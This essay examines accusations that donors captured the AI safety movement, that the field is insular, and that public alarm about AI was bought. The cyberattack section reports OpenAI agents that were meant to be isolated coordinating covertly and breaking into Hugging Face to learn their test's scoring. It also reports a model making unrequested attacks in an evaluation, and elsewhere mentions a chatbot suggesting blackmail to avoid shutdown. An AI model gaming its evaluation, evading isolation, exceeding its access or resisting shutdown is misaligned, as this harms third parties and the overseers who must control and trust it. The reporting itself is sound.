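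The refused grant fits the donors' incentives, but it is weak evidence of their motive. Coefficient Giving might think protests do not work, or that Elmore's group would use the money badly. Other advocates have complained that the large funders hold advocacy to a higher standard than research, which would disadvantage PauseAI regardless of anyone's view of Anthropic. A better test would be whether Coefficient Giving supports other groups that use methods it likes but would hurt Anthropic commercially.

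Elmore's complaint is hard to reconcile with Sacks's. Both think donors are trying to help Anthropic, but Sacks thinks they do so by paying for alarm, while Elmore thinks they do so by holding back the people who are most alarmed. Crozier (2026) sides with Sacks in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Donors could in principle do both by funding enough alarm to bring about mild rules but not a halt. Showing that anyone had such a plan would require internal documents, which no critic has produced.

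People often answer the charge that fear of AI is a sales technique by pointing to resignations. Robert O'Callahan left Google in 2026 because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already advancing too quickly. Mowshowitz writes that AI companies discourage their employees from discussing extinction in public, mostly through social pressure but sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. He argues that if companies wanted such talk as advertising, they would not silence their most worried staff, and those people would not have to resign to speak.

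This argument is persuasive about the employees but less so about the executives, who might want to choose which dangers the public hears about and who describes them. An engineer's account of a risk makes a company look reckless, but a chief executive's essay on the same risk can make it look powerful and responsible.

### Money from Anthropic's staff

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in his essay *The Flood* that employees of AI companies will soon have fortunes to spend on politics, but will find only a handful of organisations in Washington able to take the money. He is less worried that this money will corrupt safety groups than that there are too few of them to use it well. Those organisations largely share one set of tactics, so donors with different views can either support them anyway and provoke a backlash, or keep their money.

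Leicht gives the example of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages by representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would turn the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law, make them easier to enforce and give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In return, it would override many state laws on AI development. He thinks the safety gains were real and the trade was at least worth discussing. The best-known safety groups rejected it and called the limits on state law an example of industry capture.

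Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is connected to the Public First network, ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the advertisements left out the draft's safety provisions, and one ended with pictures of a candlelit vigil for dead children. He thinks the groups bet that they could get a better law by waiting, and also bet on an alliance with unions, child safety groups and populists who would never accept the trade. He finds both bets reasonable for a single organisation, but objects that almost the whole movement has made them and that other politicians will now be afraid to suggest a compromise.

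Leicht admits that he liked the draft, and he doubts that it would have passed in any case. But the money does seem as concentrated as he says. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic then doubled its contribution to $40 million. Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC linked to the group, and Anthropic employees gave another $2.15 million in one quarter, as Hindustan Times reports. Federal law limits how much employees can give directly to candidates, so the largest sums have to go through organisations.

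The dispute over the draft is also evidence against the simplest theory of capture. Anthropic has long said it prefers one national standard to a patchwork of state laws, and its leaked bill would have overridden many of those laws. Yet a group connected to the network Anthropic funds campaigned against a proposal to override state laws. Either Anthropic's funding gave it little control over the message, or the company was content to fund a campaign that made its preferred kind of law harder to pass.

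It is hard to say more because the network discloses so little. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* found that neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had disclosed the ban on using the first $20 million in federal elections, while newspapers reported the opposite. The mistaken reports made Public First look like a match for its better-funded opponents. Because Public First Action does not have to name its donors, outsiders cannot tell how much of the rest of its money comes from AI company staff. In *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000 to the network's super PAC, told Transformer that this arrangement "seems pretty standard".

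Leicht wants donors to build new groups that can speak to both parties and disagree with one another about issues such as state law. Such groups would give a politician like Trahan somebody to negotiate with. They would do less to satisfy critics who object to the source of the money, because they would still depend on people who made their fortunes from Anthropic shares.

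## The charge that the movement is closed to outside evidence

Critics argue that people in AI safety let weak claims about AI pass unchecked because they depend on one main funder, socialise together and read the same websites. New advocacy groups would add little variety to the field if their staff had learned about AI from the same forums, fellowships and friends as everyone else in it.

If a group is closed to outside evidence, its claims may still be true, but its members' agreement is weaker evidence for them. Suppose five people review a paper, and each has a 30 percent chance of missing a mistake in it. If they judge independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 400. If four of them trust the first reviewer's judgment, the chance stays at 30 percent, but a reader who sees five approvals will think a missed mistake is much less likely than that.

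Critics therefore need examples of weak claims that the field accepted and that outsiders would have caught, not just evidence that people in the field know one another.

### How the community checks its own work

The main academic study of these habits is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. It appeared in First Monday, in the same special issue as Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL. To learn how the field sustains itself, Ahmed and colleagues study its web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes their method as an ethnography, a close study of how a group behaves.

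Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. Their paper opens with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, finds forums that discuss it and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. The same community has then given her the worry, her career plan and much of the research she would use to decide whether the worry is justified. Ahmed and colleagues call this an "epistemic community", a group that shares both its values and its ways of producing knowledge. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, they also noted its members' heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and saw a risk that they would all think alike.

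The study explains well how a belief could spread without much checking, but it does not measure how often mistakes get through. It also deliberately leaves out other communities, so it cannot show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. Economists, too, read the same books when they are students and get jobs through people they know. AI ethics may be no more open than AI safety. A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that safety and ethics researchers both keep mostly to their own field, with only fragile links between the two.

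The special issue had its own difficulties with outside review. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, said that several of the papers had struggled to find a publisher. Earlier reviewers had found them too negative or too general about people in computing. The editors designed a "supportive" process in which contributors reviewed one another's work. They may be right that the first reviewers were protecting their own profession. But a safety researcher who publishes on a forum because journal reviewers dismiss talk of superintelligence could defend that choice in the same way, and an outsider would have equal reason to be wary of both.

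Ahmed's complaint about disclosure is easier to act on. She told Hendrix that some professors took money from the FTX Future Fund to get out of teaching for a semester without looking into the ideas behind it. She and her colleagues had also seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. Leaving out such connections makes the problem of the five reviewers worse, because readers who do not know that two groups share a funder and a forum will count their views as two independent opinions.

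People in the field know that they tend to defer to one another. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews from March 2023 to February 2024, asked participants to answer from their own picture of the world as far as possible, rather than defer to others. This was sensible, but someone who has spent years on the same forums may not be able to tell which opinions are their own.

The field also does much of its work without academic peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about extinction avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Contributors to the movement's forums disagree about how much these researchers lost. One argued that nearly every discipline has adopted peer review, and that the people who designed those disciplines were about as clever as effective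 altruists and had more experience. Another replied that a blog post takes far less time than a paper, and that few conference papers are widely read. This is a good defence of blogging as a way to spread ideas, but friendly commenters are still likely to miss mistakes they share with the author.

There is some evidence that the community changes its views, or at least the topics it discusses. *From paperclips to bombs* used a text classifier to track how its members wrote about different kinds of AI risk. Discussion shifted strongly toward tangible risks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and slightly further after GPT-4. Most authors wrote about the whole range of risks, so the shift did not come from a separate faction. A completely closed group would not have reacted like this. But new products are hard to ignore, and writing more about tangible risks does not show that anyone listened to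 Gebru or Narayanan.

### Critics who depended on the same money

Some of the most detailed versions of this charge come from people inside the movement. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the study of existential risk lacks a rigorous and safe method and relies too much on the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism that counts total wellbeing. A scholar who accepts all three will regard a civilisation whose technology has stalled as a catastrophe almost as bad as extinction, while most other people would not. Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to consider more definitions, methods and points of view.

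Cremer and Kemp also counted the grants in Open Philanthropy's database. As of 1 December 2021, it listed $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and $37 million for other work on global catastrophes. They noted that some of the AI grants were unrelated to existential risk. More than $14 million had gone to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cremer worked.

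In a forum post also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer said the paper was the most emotionally draining she and Kemp had ever written. She said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it, whether it would upset the people they criticised, and whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. She did not say any funder had threatened them. The post is good evidence that researchers feared losing money and that this fear was strong enough to end friendships, but it does not show whether the fear was justified.

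The paper's forum post drew 253 comments, and the movement later ran an essay contest for criticism of itself. But *How democratic is effective altruism really* quotes Cremer as saying that she was "entirely unsuccessful" in getting effective altruists to adopt any of her suggestions, which she had taken to MacAskill and others. She wanted protection for whistleblowers, money for critical work, transparent funding decisions, and some bottom-up control over funding. She was fairly sure about some of these ideas and thought the movement should hire someone full time to work on them, while others needed more study first.

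After FTX collapsed, at least one other insider thought she had been right. *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows* expresses surprise at how little public discussion her proposals received. It calls many of them obviously worth doing, but says democratic control of funding would be more complicated. This exception seems fair, because a whistleblower hotline would cost very little, whereas a vote on grants would require someone to decide who counts as a member of the movement, which nobody can do.

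In January 2023 a group of anonymous members published *Doing EA Better*, a very long forum post. It argued that the movement readily accepts shallow criticism, such as a correction to a cost estimate, but resists deep criticism of its basic assumptions or of who holds power in it. When readers asked for examples of work that fear had suppressed, the group answered that there were few because people had not published them. It pointed to Cremer and Kemp's paper, its own anonymity, and several commenters who said they had kept quiet to protect their access to funding.

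The commenters' stories are useful, but the first part of the answer makes the charge almost impossible to refute. If published criticism is taken as evidence of faults, and its absence as evidence of fear, no result could count in the movement's favour. Confidential interviews with grantees would avoid this problem, especially if they included researchers who depend on other large funders, since people who rely on government grants also have to please their superiors.

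### How grantmakers decide

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for binding rules on advanced AI. In June 2025, after the main funders had turned it down and it had run out of money to pay staff, he published a long complaint on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had looked up the AI safety grantmakers at five institutions: Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview and Macroscopic Ventures. According to their biographies and LinkedIn profiles, none had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional philanthropy. This claim covers only AI safety grantmakers; he also mentions a Longview employee who had run nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for ten years.

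He argues that this matters because nobody can observe how much a grant has reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe. Grantmakers who cannot learn from their results need to learn from people who have done similar work elsewhere, but these grantmakers had mostly learned from one another.

Green-Lowe had spent five years running competitions for homelessness grants in about 30 counties, under published rules that set the points for each result. Each AI funder sent him a few paragraphs or less, with no scores. Open Philanthropy lists six considerations for AI governance grants but says it judges them "holistically". At the Long-Term Future Fund, managers score each application from −5 to +5, and at one point an application needed an average of 2.9 to succeed. The fund does not say what earns a 3 rather than a 2. One of its managers had once suggested measuring grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million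 reduction in the risk of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percent would score 100. He later told Green-Lowe that such estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to use qualitative judgement.

Green-Lowe acknowledges his obvious grievance. He also sent the five funders a draft and corrected some facts. His evidence that the process is informal is strong because it consists largely of what the funders wrote to him. His claim that formal scoring would lead to better decisions is less convincing. Funders who award points for "number of meetings with Congress" can check the number, but they can only guess whether meetings reduce the risk. If the same people wrote the scoring rules, they would probably build their existing beliefs into the rules. Experienced grantmakers from other foundations would bring in outside knowledge more directly, and hiring a few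 is the better of his two main recommendations.

Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, had answered earlier complaints of this kind in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (November 2024). He wrote that the organisation turned down most of what it saw, for many reasons, and that most outsiders' guesses about why were wrong. Often, he said, it liked a project but was not the right funder for it. He added that it also advised more than 20 other philanthropists and had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them in the past year. He hoped that other donors as large as Good Ventures would appear, with different strategies.

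Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises, including whether AI could cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan is one such grantee. Muehlhauser added that grantees often campaigned for opposing policies, and that most of the money had gone to training people and basic research rather than particular proposals.

A commenter replied that calling Open Philanthropy open was misleading when Good Ventures, which supplied the money, was more cautious. He thought public criticism of Moskovitz could hurt an applicant's chances, and estimated that Good Ventures accounted for 95 percent or more of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied the figure. Coefficient Giving later reported over $100 million from other donors in 2024. If Good Ventures gave the roughly $600 million that the commenter assumed, its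 share was about 86 percent, although the commenter wanted to exclude from the calculation any money that other donors would have given anyway. Muehlhauser conceded that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy work. He said he could find other funders for such projects, and that good applications were scarcer than donors.

Nobody in this exchange disputed that dissenters had received grants. It matters more whether their arguments changed any decisions, and neither side gave an example. Muehlhauser has at least described how he treats other people's opinions. He wrote in another post that, on his own reasoning since 2010, superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone, but that he is more agnostic once he considers comparable cases and the views of others who have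 studied the subject. A grantmaker closed to outside evidence would have no reason to make that adjustment. But it matters a great deal whose views he considers, and he did not say.

### Numbers without a track record

The technical critics point to particular claims that they think were accepted too easily. In July 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, which examines how the probability of extinction could be estimated. Insurers can count past car accidents, but there is no record of earlier civilisations that built advanced AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid using the laws of motion, but there is no comparable theory of AI. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and a good record of forecasting elections and wars is little evidence of skill at forecasting very rare events.

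Forecasters are often scored by the square of the difference between their probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if it does not happen, because otherwise nobody would be left to score them. If extinction does not happen this decade, someone who gave it a 1 percent chance scores 0.0001, and someone who gave it a one-in-a-million chance scores almost exactly zero. Their scores are nearly the same even though their probabilities differ by a factor of ten thousand.

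In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on ordinary questions) put it at 0.38 percent. The groups still disagreed after months of discussion, so the forecasts did little to settle how large the risk is. Coefficient Giving, the movement's main funder, provides most of the institute's money, even though the institute's results help the movement's critics. This is evidence against the strongest form of the charge.

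Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these estimates and should prefer measures that make sense across a wide range of them. They are right on the first point, which also applies to estimates close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) sets out a different view of the future. It distinguishes inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from the much slower process of organisations changing how they work. A hospital, for example, will not let software prescribe drugs as soon as it passes a medical exam. Where mistakes have serious consequences, organisations give a system more freedom only after it has proved reliable, and those that move too fast face legal penalties and lawsuits. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the effects of AI to take decades.

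"AI as Normal Technology" applies the same reasoning to scenarios in which an AI system seizes control. It argues that a system that misunderstood simple instructions would fail at small tasks long before anyone gave it power over important ones. It also favours resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage when something goes wrong, over laws meant to limit most people's access to powerful models. Such laws would concentrate AI in fewer companies, which could make a single failure worse. The essay's argument depends on organisations being careful, and competition may make them less so. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote it, later published a joint essay with the forecasters behind "AI 2027", who expect far faster change, so the two sides are able to engage with each other's arguments.

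### What engineers already knew

Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, who studies system safety at Delft University of Technology, make a more practical objection. Their paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* responds to a well-known 2016 agenda by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others, which treats an accident as a gap between what the designer wanted and what the machine does. The agenda's example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish faster, or cover its cameras to avoid seeing any mess. Raji and Dobbe looked at real failures and found that this view of accidents covers only some of them. People also choose the wrong task, ignore warnings, or use a system in settings it was never meant for.

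The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 shows the difference. An Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Its software had not been designed to expect pedestrians outside crossings, a problem the 2016 agenda could describe. But Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking and cut the number of safety operators in each vehicle from two to one, and the remaining operator was looking at her phone. Either better software or a second operator might have saved Herzberg.

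Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long treated safety as a property of a whole system, including its managers. Raji and Dobbe can fairly complain that early AI safety research took little from these engineers. This may be the clearest example of useful outside knowledge that the field was slow to pick up. The field could adopt this approach without giving up any belief about extinction, and the recent proposals for auditors and incident reports suggest that parts of the field have done so.

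### The bioterrorism papers

The most damaging example of weak checking appeared in November 2023 on LessWrong, one of the movement's own forums, in a post by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. One argument in a policy paper for restricting powerful open models was that they might help terrorists make biological weapons. 1a3orn read every source cited for this claim and concluded that none was good evidence. The best were statements by Anthropic, which relied on data that outsiders could not see. Most of the others led back to one classroom exercise, in which students used chatbots to learn how someone might obtain a pandemic virus.

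The exercise had no control group of similar students given an hour with a search engine, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added. The long list of citations made one weak result look like several. 1a3orn also found that Open Philanthropy had funded almost all the papers he thought were bad, and accused it of paying for research that would reach the same conclusion whatever the facts were.

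This is what we would expect if the charge were true, and it is more persuasive than any network map because it shows the actual mistake. But the accusation about the funder went too far. In January 2024, RAND published an experiment in which some teams planned a biological attack using a language model and the internet, while others used only the internet. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. RAND published this result, which weakened the case for alarm, even though it had accepted millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy for biosecurity the year before.

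Planning an attack is different from doing the laboratory work, which Hong and colleagues tested in a randomised trial reported in February 2026. They gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory with tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code. Of these novices, 77 could use mid-2025 language models as well as the internet, and 76 had the internet only. Four people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with five without it.

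The result favours the sceptics, because the trial had the control group that the earlier papers lacked and the models gave novices no significant help. But people with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, so the trial does not show that the models were useless. In cell culture, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI moderately reducing a novice's chances or more than doubling them. Because so few people finished, the trial could have missed a real effect on the main result.

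The models tested are also more than a year old, and there seems to be no similar trial of 2026 models. As in 2023, advocates have too little evidence to say that AI gives amateurs much help with biological weapons, though the evidence is now better and some of it supports their claim.

### Cyberattacks and the Hugging Face break-in

The evidence on hacking has moved in the other direction. In May 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI progress on its cyber tasks had been faster than the earlier trend. In September, according to The Next Web, it tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, with OpenAI's filters for cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on software suppliers outside its assignment. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent. The institute is a government body, though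 some of its first researchers came from groups that had received Open Philanthropy money. The tests show what the model can do without its filters, but they are much weaker evidence about the version that customers use.

The July break-in at Hugging Face was a real attack, not a simulation. According to METR's report, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test of their hacking skills, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

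*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Christiano and others, described this kind of behaviour as reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. At the time the worry was mostly about toy examples and imaginary robots, and outsiders could reasonably have called it speculation by a small circle. The break-in confirms that the problem is real. It also weakens part of *AI as Normal Technology*, since the agents got into another company's systems though nobody had trusted them with access.

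Raji and Dobbe's account fits the break-in just as well. OpenAI believed its agents were isolated when they were not, and tens of thousands of messages passed before the company understood what had happened. Those were failures of supervision and ordinary computer security, and improving both might have stopped the attack regardless of the agents' goal. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this is why they recommend layers of defence. The agents were pursuing a better score and showed no sign of seeking to rule the world, so the incident does not support any particular probability of extinction.

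Someone who follows the evidence should now be more worried about AI systems that hack on their own than they were in 2023, and more careful in what they say about amateurs and biological weapons. Both results are public, so anyone can check whether the groups that cite the 700 agents also mention the four people out of 77.

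## The charge that public alarm about AI was bought

Many Americans distrusted AI well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In November 2025, David Sacks argued on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups funded by effective altruist billionaires had manufactured this distrust, as Roytburg reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's map of the funding and a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

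Astroturfing is paid campaigning that hides its sponsor so that the public will mistake it for a popular movement. A charity that buys an advertisement and signs it is advocating openly, however much it spends. A foundation that pays a reporter's salary is funding journalism, provided that editors independent of the foundation decide what to print.

Sacks also claims that the campaign worked, but documenting every payment on Weiss-Blatt's map would not show that Americans would otherwise like AI.

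Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that technology had greatly improved human life, that AI had enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on those risks. The spokesperson was describing the organisation's intentions, not denying that it paid for groups that warn the public. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, answered the charge more directly, saying that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about.

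For most of the past decade, the donors tried to persuade universities, think tanks and governments rather than the public. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars doing so, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Their funding for public outreach goes mainly to newsrooms, video creators and protest organisers.

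### Reporters whose salaries come from outside

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters in newsrooms and pays their salaries. Newsrooms that have hosted them include Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian, NBC News and the Los Angeles Times. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* identifies Open Philanthropy as the center's largest donor. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. The Tarbell fellowship grew from 7 reporters in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

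Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write, and that it chooses applicants for their journalism and knowledge of AI, regardless of their views. Fellows' stories go through the same fact-checking as other stories at the host outlet.

The Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found many about safety and regulation. Its examples include chatbots that might encourage self-harm, leaks of sensitive data, deepfakes, cheating, bias in AI models and data centres' energy use. Most of these are the present harms that Gebru and Bender accuse the same donors of ignoring. Few of the articles were about extinction, which is evidence against the idea that the donors were paying for stories about it.

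They may still have bought gloomier coverage overall. The Examiner did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, and it acknowledges that negative headlines attract more readers, which would push any reporter toward gloomier stories. The work of the fellow at the South China Morning Post looks ordinary for a technology reporter. One story was about a Chinese company whose researchers had become more efficient with AI, and another, a few days later, was about a study of chatbots that flatter their users.

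Tarbell also pays for individual stories. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile commentary, calculates that these grants average more than $7,600 and can reach $20,000. A panel scores the proposals, and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. Dossier argues that an organisation that can choose which reporters get paid has no need to edit their copy. This is a good argument, and it also applies to the fellowships. NBC News took on its Tarbell fellow in September 2025 and announced large layoffs a month later. A newsroom that is cutting staff will report more on whatever subject an outsider pays for, just as congressional offices learned more about AI when Open Philanthropy paid for specialists.

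Dossier is wrong that readers cannot know who paid for such stories. It begins by quoting the line at the end of them that names Tarbell as a funder. Few readers will trace that funding back to Moskovitz, but the stories disclose a funder, whereas astroturfing hides its backers.

The hardest case for the firewall is an article by the NBC fellow about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its critics. One of those critics was the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell and so helped pay the reporter. NBC disclosed this, but an editor could still reasonably have given the story to someone else, because readers who learn of the connection will trust the article less even if it is entirely accurate. Money from AI companies creates similar problems. The Washington Post disclosed in its report on paid creators that it has a content partnership with OpenAI.

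### Paid videos

ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, drew just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. It then paid established creators. One collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of Hank Green's science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects through a programme with a planned budget of $100,000 a month.

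Such sponsorship is open advocacy if the video names the sponsor. It also doesn't necessarily persuade the video's creator. Green said he leaned toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, though he took the other views seriously and wanted his audience to hear several.

The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley is closer to what the charge describes. It supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 percent of what they made during that time concerned AI's effects on society. They could cover workplace automation as easily as catastrophe, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly posts about jobs. But viewers can't know about the quota unless the creator mentions it. When someone who normally reviews romance novels suddenly seems worried about AI, it will look as if the worry is spreading by itself.

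The creators' methods deserve more criticism than their funding. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told the fellows about a video that had flopped, on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. He changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Spartz had a source for the word, but he chose it because it frightened more people, as a tabloid editor would have done without any donor funding.

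### Paid organisers

Irreplaceable, a campaign that launched on 28 August 2026, wants AI development paused and AI put under public control. It advertised for organisers at $2,000 a week. Each would cover about a dozen large campuses and help students stage walkouts in October. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that the plan covered more than 100 colleges. That would take eight or nine organisers and cost less than $20,000 a week in pay.

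Irreplaceable has strong ties to the AI safety movement. Its strategist, Jeremy Ornstein, also works for the Center for AI Safety, and the founder of a fellowship for AI safety communicators said the campaign originated there. Other staff came from climate groups such as the Sunrise Movement. The campaign's website mentions an education fund and an action fund but names no donors.

Paying organisers does not make a protest fake. Unions and environmental groups often do it, and Irreplaceable advertised the wage and the work. Its secrecy about donors is harder to defend. A student deciding whether to join might want to know if the money comes from Moskovitz, an Anthropic employee or a climate foundation. Pull The Plug, a British group that disrupts industry events, has a similar problem. Its organisers say an anonymous person who works in the AI industry supports it, according to Formosa Deportiva's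 *Pull the plug*, a reprinted news report.

Students did walk out that October, in a national day of action whose timing and demand for a freeze match Irreplaceable's plan. Organisers expected protests at more than 50 locations. At Florida A&M University, students working with the civil rights group Dream Defenders talked about surveillance and software that rejects job applicants (WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*). In Boston, the head of the state teachers' union joined in and called for "schools, not screens" (Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House*, 2026). Whoever paid for the planning, the protesters had their own complaints, and extinction was not prominent among them.

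A smaller protest in Connecticut a few weeks later seems to have needed no outside organiser or money, though the students had absorbed a national argument about AI. An arts school in New Haven upset a student named Gabriel by celebrating him with an AI-generated poster. He and a fellow student, Ash Emka, planned a petition and then a walkout, and nearly 200 students left class. WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026) quotes Emka, a poet, on the water that data centres use and her fear that companies will train models on her writing.

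### The accusation reaches the government

In September 2026 President Trump and a Pentagon official took up the accusation. Dario Amodei had called for slower AI development, and other heads of AI companies had broadly agreed. Trump replied that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Scribner. He also wrote that people would soon find out whom the doomsayers were working for. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian, told Fox News that there was "no doubt this is a coordinated campaign to scare people". Mother Jones reports that he pointed to the growing sums effective altruists spend in Washington. But that money pays for lobbying officials, so it is poor evidence of a campaign to frighten the public.

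The Pentagon then ran its own campaign, with slogans that included "No dooming" and the one about Americanism. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called the philosophy "defective altruism". The posts came from government accounts, so they were not astroturfing, but they did use public money to try to change people's opinions.

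The memo that circulated in the White House that month went into more detail. Curi and Caputo obtained it for Axios and report that one of Trump's outside advisers wrote it. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families" and foreigners over citizens, and named Amodei as one of the people who built its network. A passage on "the Anthropic knot" covers Amodei's sister Daniela and her marriage to Holden Karnofsky. The adviser also mentioned abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without connecting them to Amodei.

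The marriage and the early funding are real. The rest characterizes effective altruists and has no bearing on whether anyone bought public opinion. Some of the press coverage was worse. The New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult" and ran a story about the sex life of Nate Soares's partner. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligent AI, but the Post barely discussed his work. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, did make an argument. Yáñez-Richards reports that he compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism because in both cases a small group claims special knowledge of the future and uses it to restrict everyone else. That is an objection to experts having too much power, and it would apply equally if they were unpaid.

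Peter Singer answered in a newspaper column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, where he writes that he first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. He thinks the memo's author exaggerated his importance by presenting him as the movement's philosophical authority. The author also revived Singer's most controversial opinions without showing that they had influenced the movement. Singer cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with effective altruism, in which 61 percent would direct the movement's resources to the present suffering of people and animals, and 35 percent to long-term causes, which then included AI safety.

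Singer's view is useful because he has often complained that some effective altruists pay too much attention to extinction. He now thinks controlling AI is no longer a long-term problem, citing the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of Anthropic's Jacob Coxon. He doesn't discuss who paid for what, and neither did Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism when Agence France-Presse interviewed him in November. Robinson said the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them, and that he saw the scrutiny as a chance to explain them better, according to Khaleej Times. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, was glad the movement has no leader, though he admitted that its story sometimes goes untold as a result.

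Donors are also unlikely to explain the worry about AI inside Trump's administration. In May 2026 Sacks persuaded Trump, in a last-minute call, to scrap an executive order that would have put AI models through a long government review. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that White House staff had negotiated over the order for months, and that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, feared AI-led attacks on the banking system and was unhappy that the order was scrapped.

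### The industry's campaigns

Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants light federal rules instead of state laws, began in August 2025, three months before Sacks made his accusation. It said it had $140 million committed, largely from the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Its non-profit arm, Build American AI, can run issue ads without naming its donors.

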